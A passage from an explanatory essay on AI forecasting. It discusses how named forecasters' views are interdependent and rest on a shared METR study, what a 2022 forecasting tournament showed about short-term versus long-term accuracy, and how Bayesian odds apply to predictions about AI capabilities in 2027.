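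Forecasters who seem to agree independently may also be repeating each other. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her November post. Patel worked on parts of his essay with Thomas Larsen, who has also written with Lifland. In August, Kokotajlo chose one of his growth rates partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Cotra, Patel, Lifland and Kokotajlo all cite METR's study of Anthropic, so if that study is wrong, their new forecasts will all be wrong too.

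Results can also depend on each other, as they did for the tournament's four AI questions. A forecaster who treats every new benchmark score as independent evidence will soon put nearly all the weight on one theory, with little justification.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so success over a year or two may be a poor reason to trust someone's forecast for 2040. In the example, this would mean that the result was almost equally probable under the trend model and the obstacle theory. If those probabilities were 55% and 50%, a success would raise the forecast only from 54% to 55%. However, the tournament compared people, many of whom had no explicit model, and most of its questions were about subjects other than AI. A correct short-term prediction should count for more when the theory behind it explains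 why its long-term predictions depend on the same cause.

Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects AI at least that capable, so Erdil's predictions could come true without favouring his view over Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo also thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. If he puts the chance at 55% and a sceptic puts it at 10%, full automation that year would favour Kokotajlo by 5.5 to one, while its absence would favour the sceptic by only two to one.
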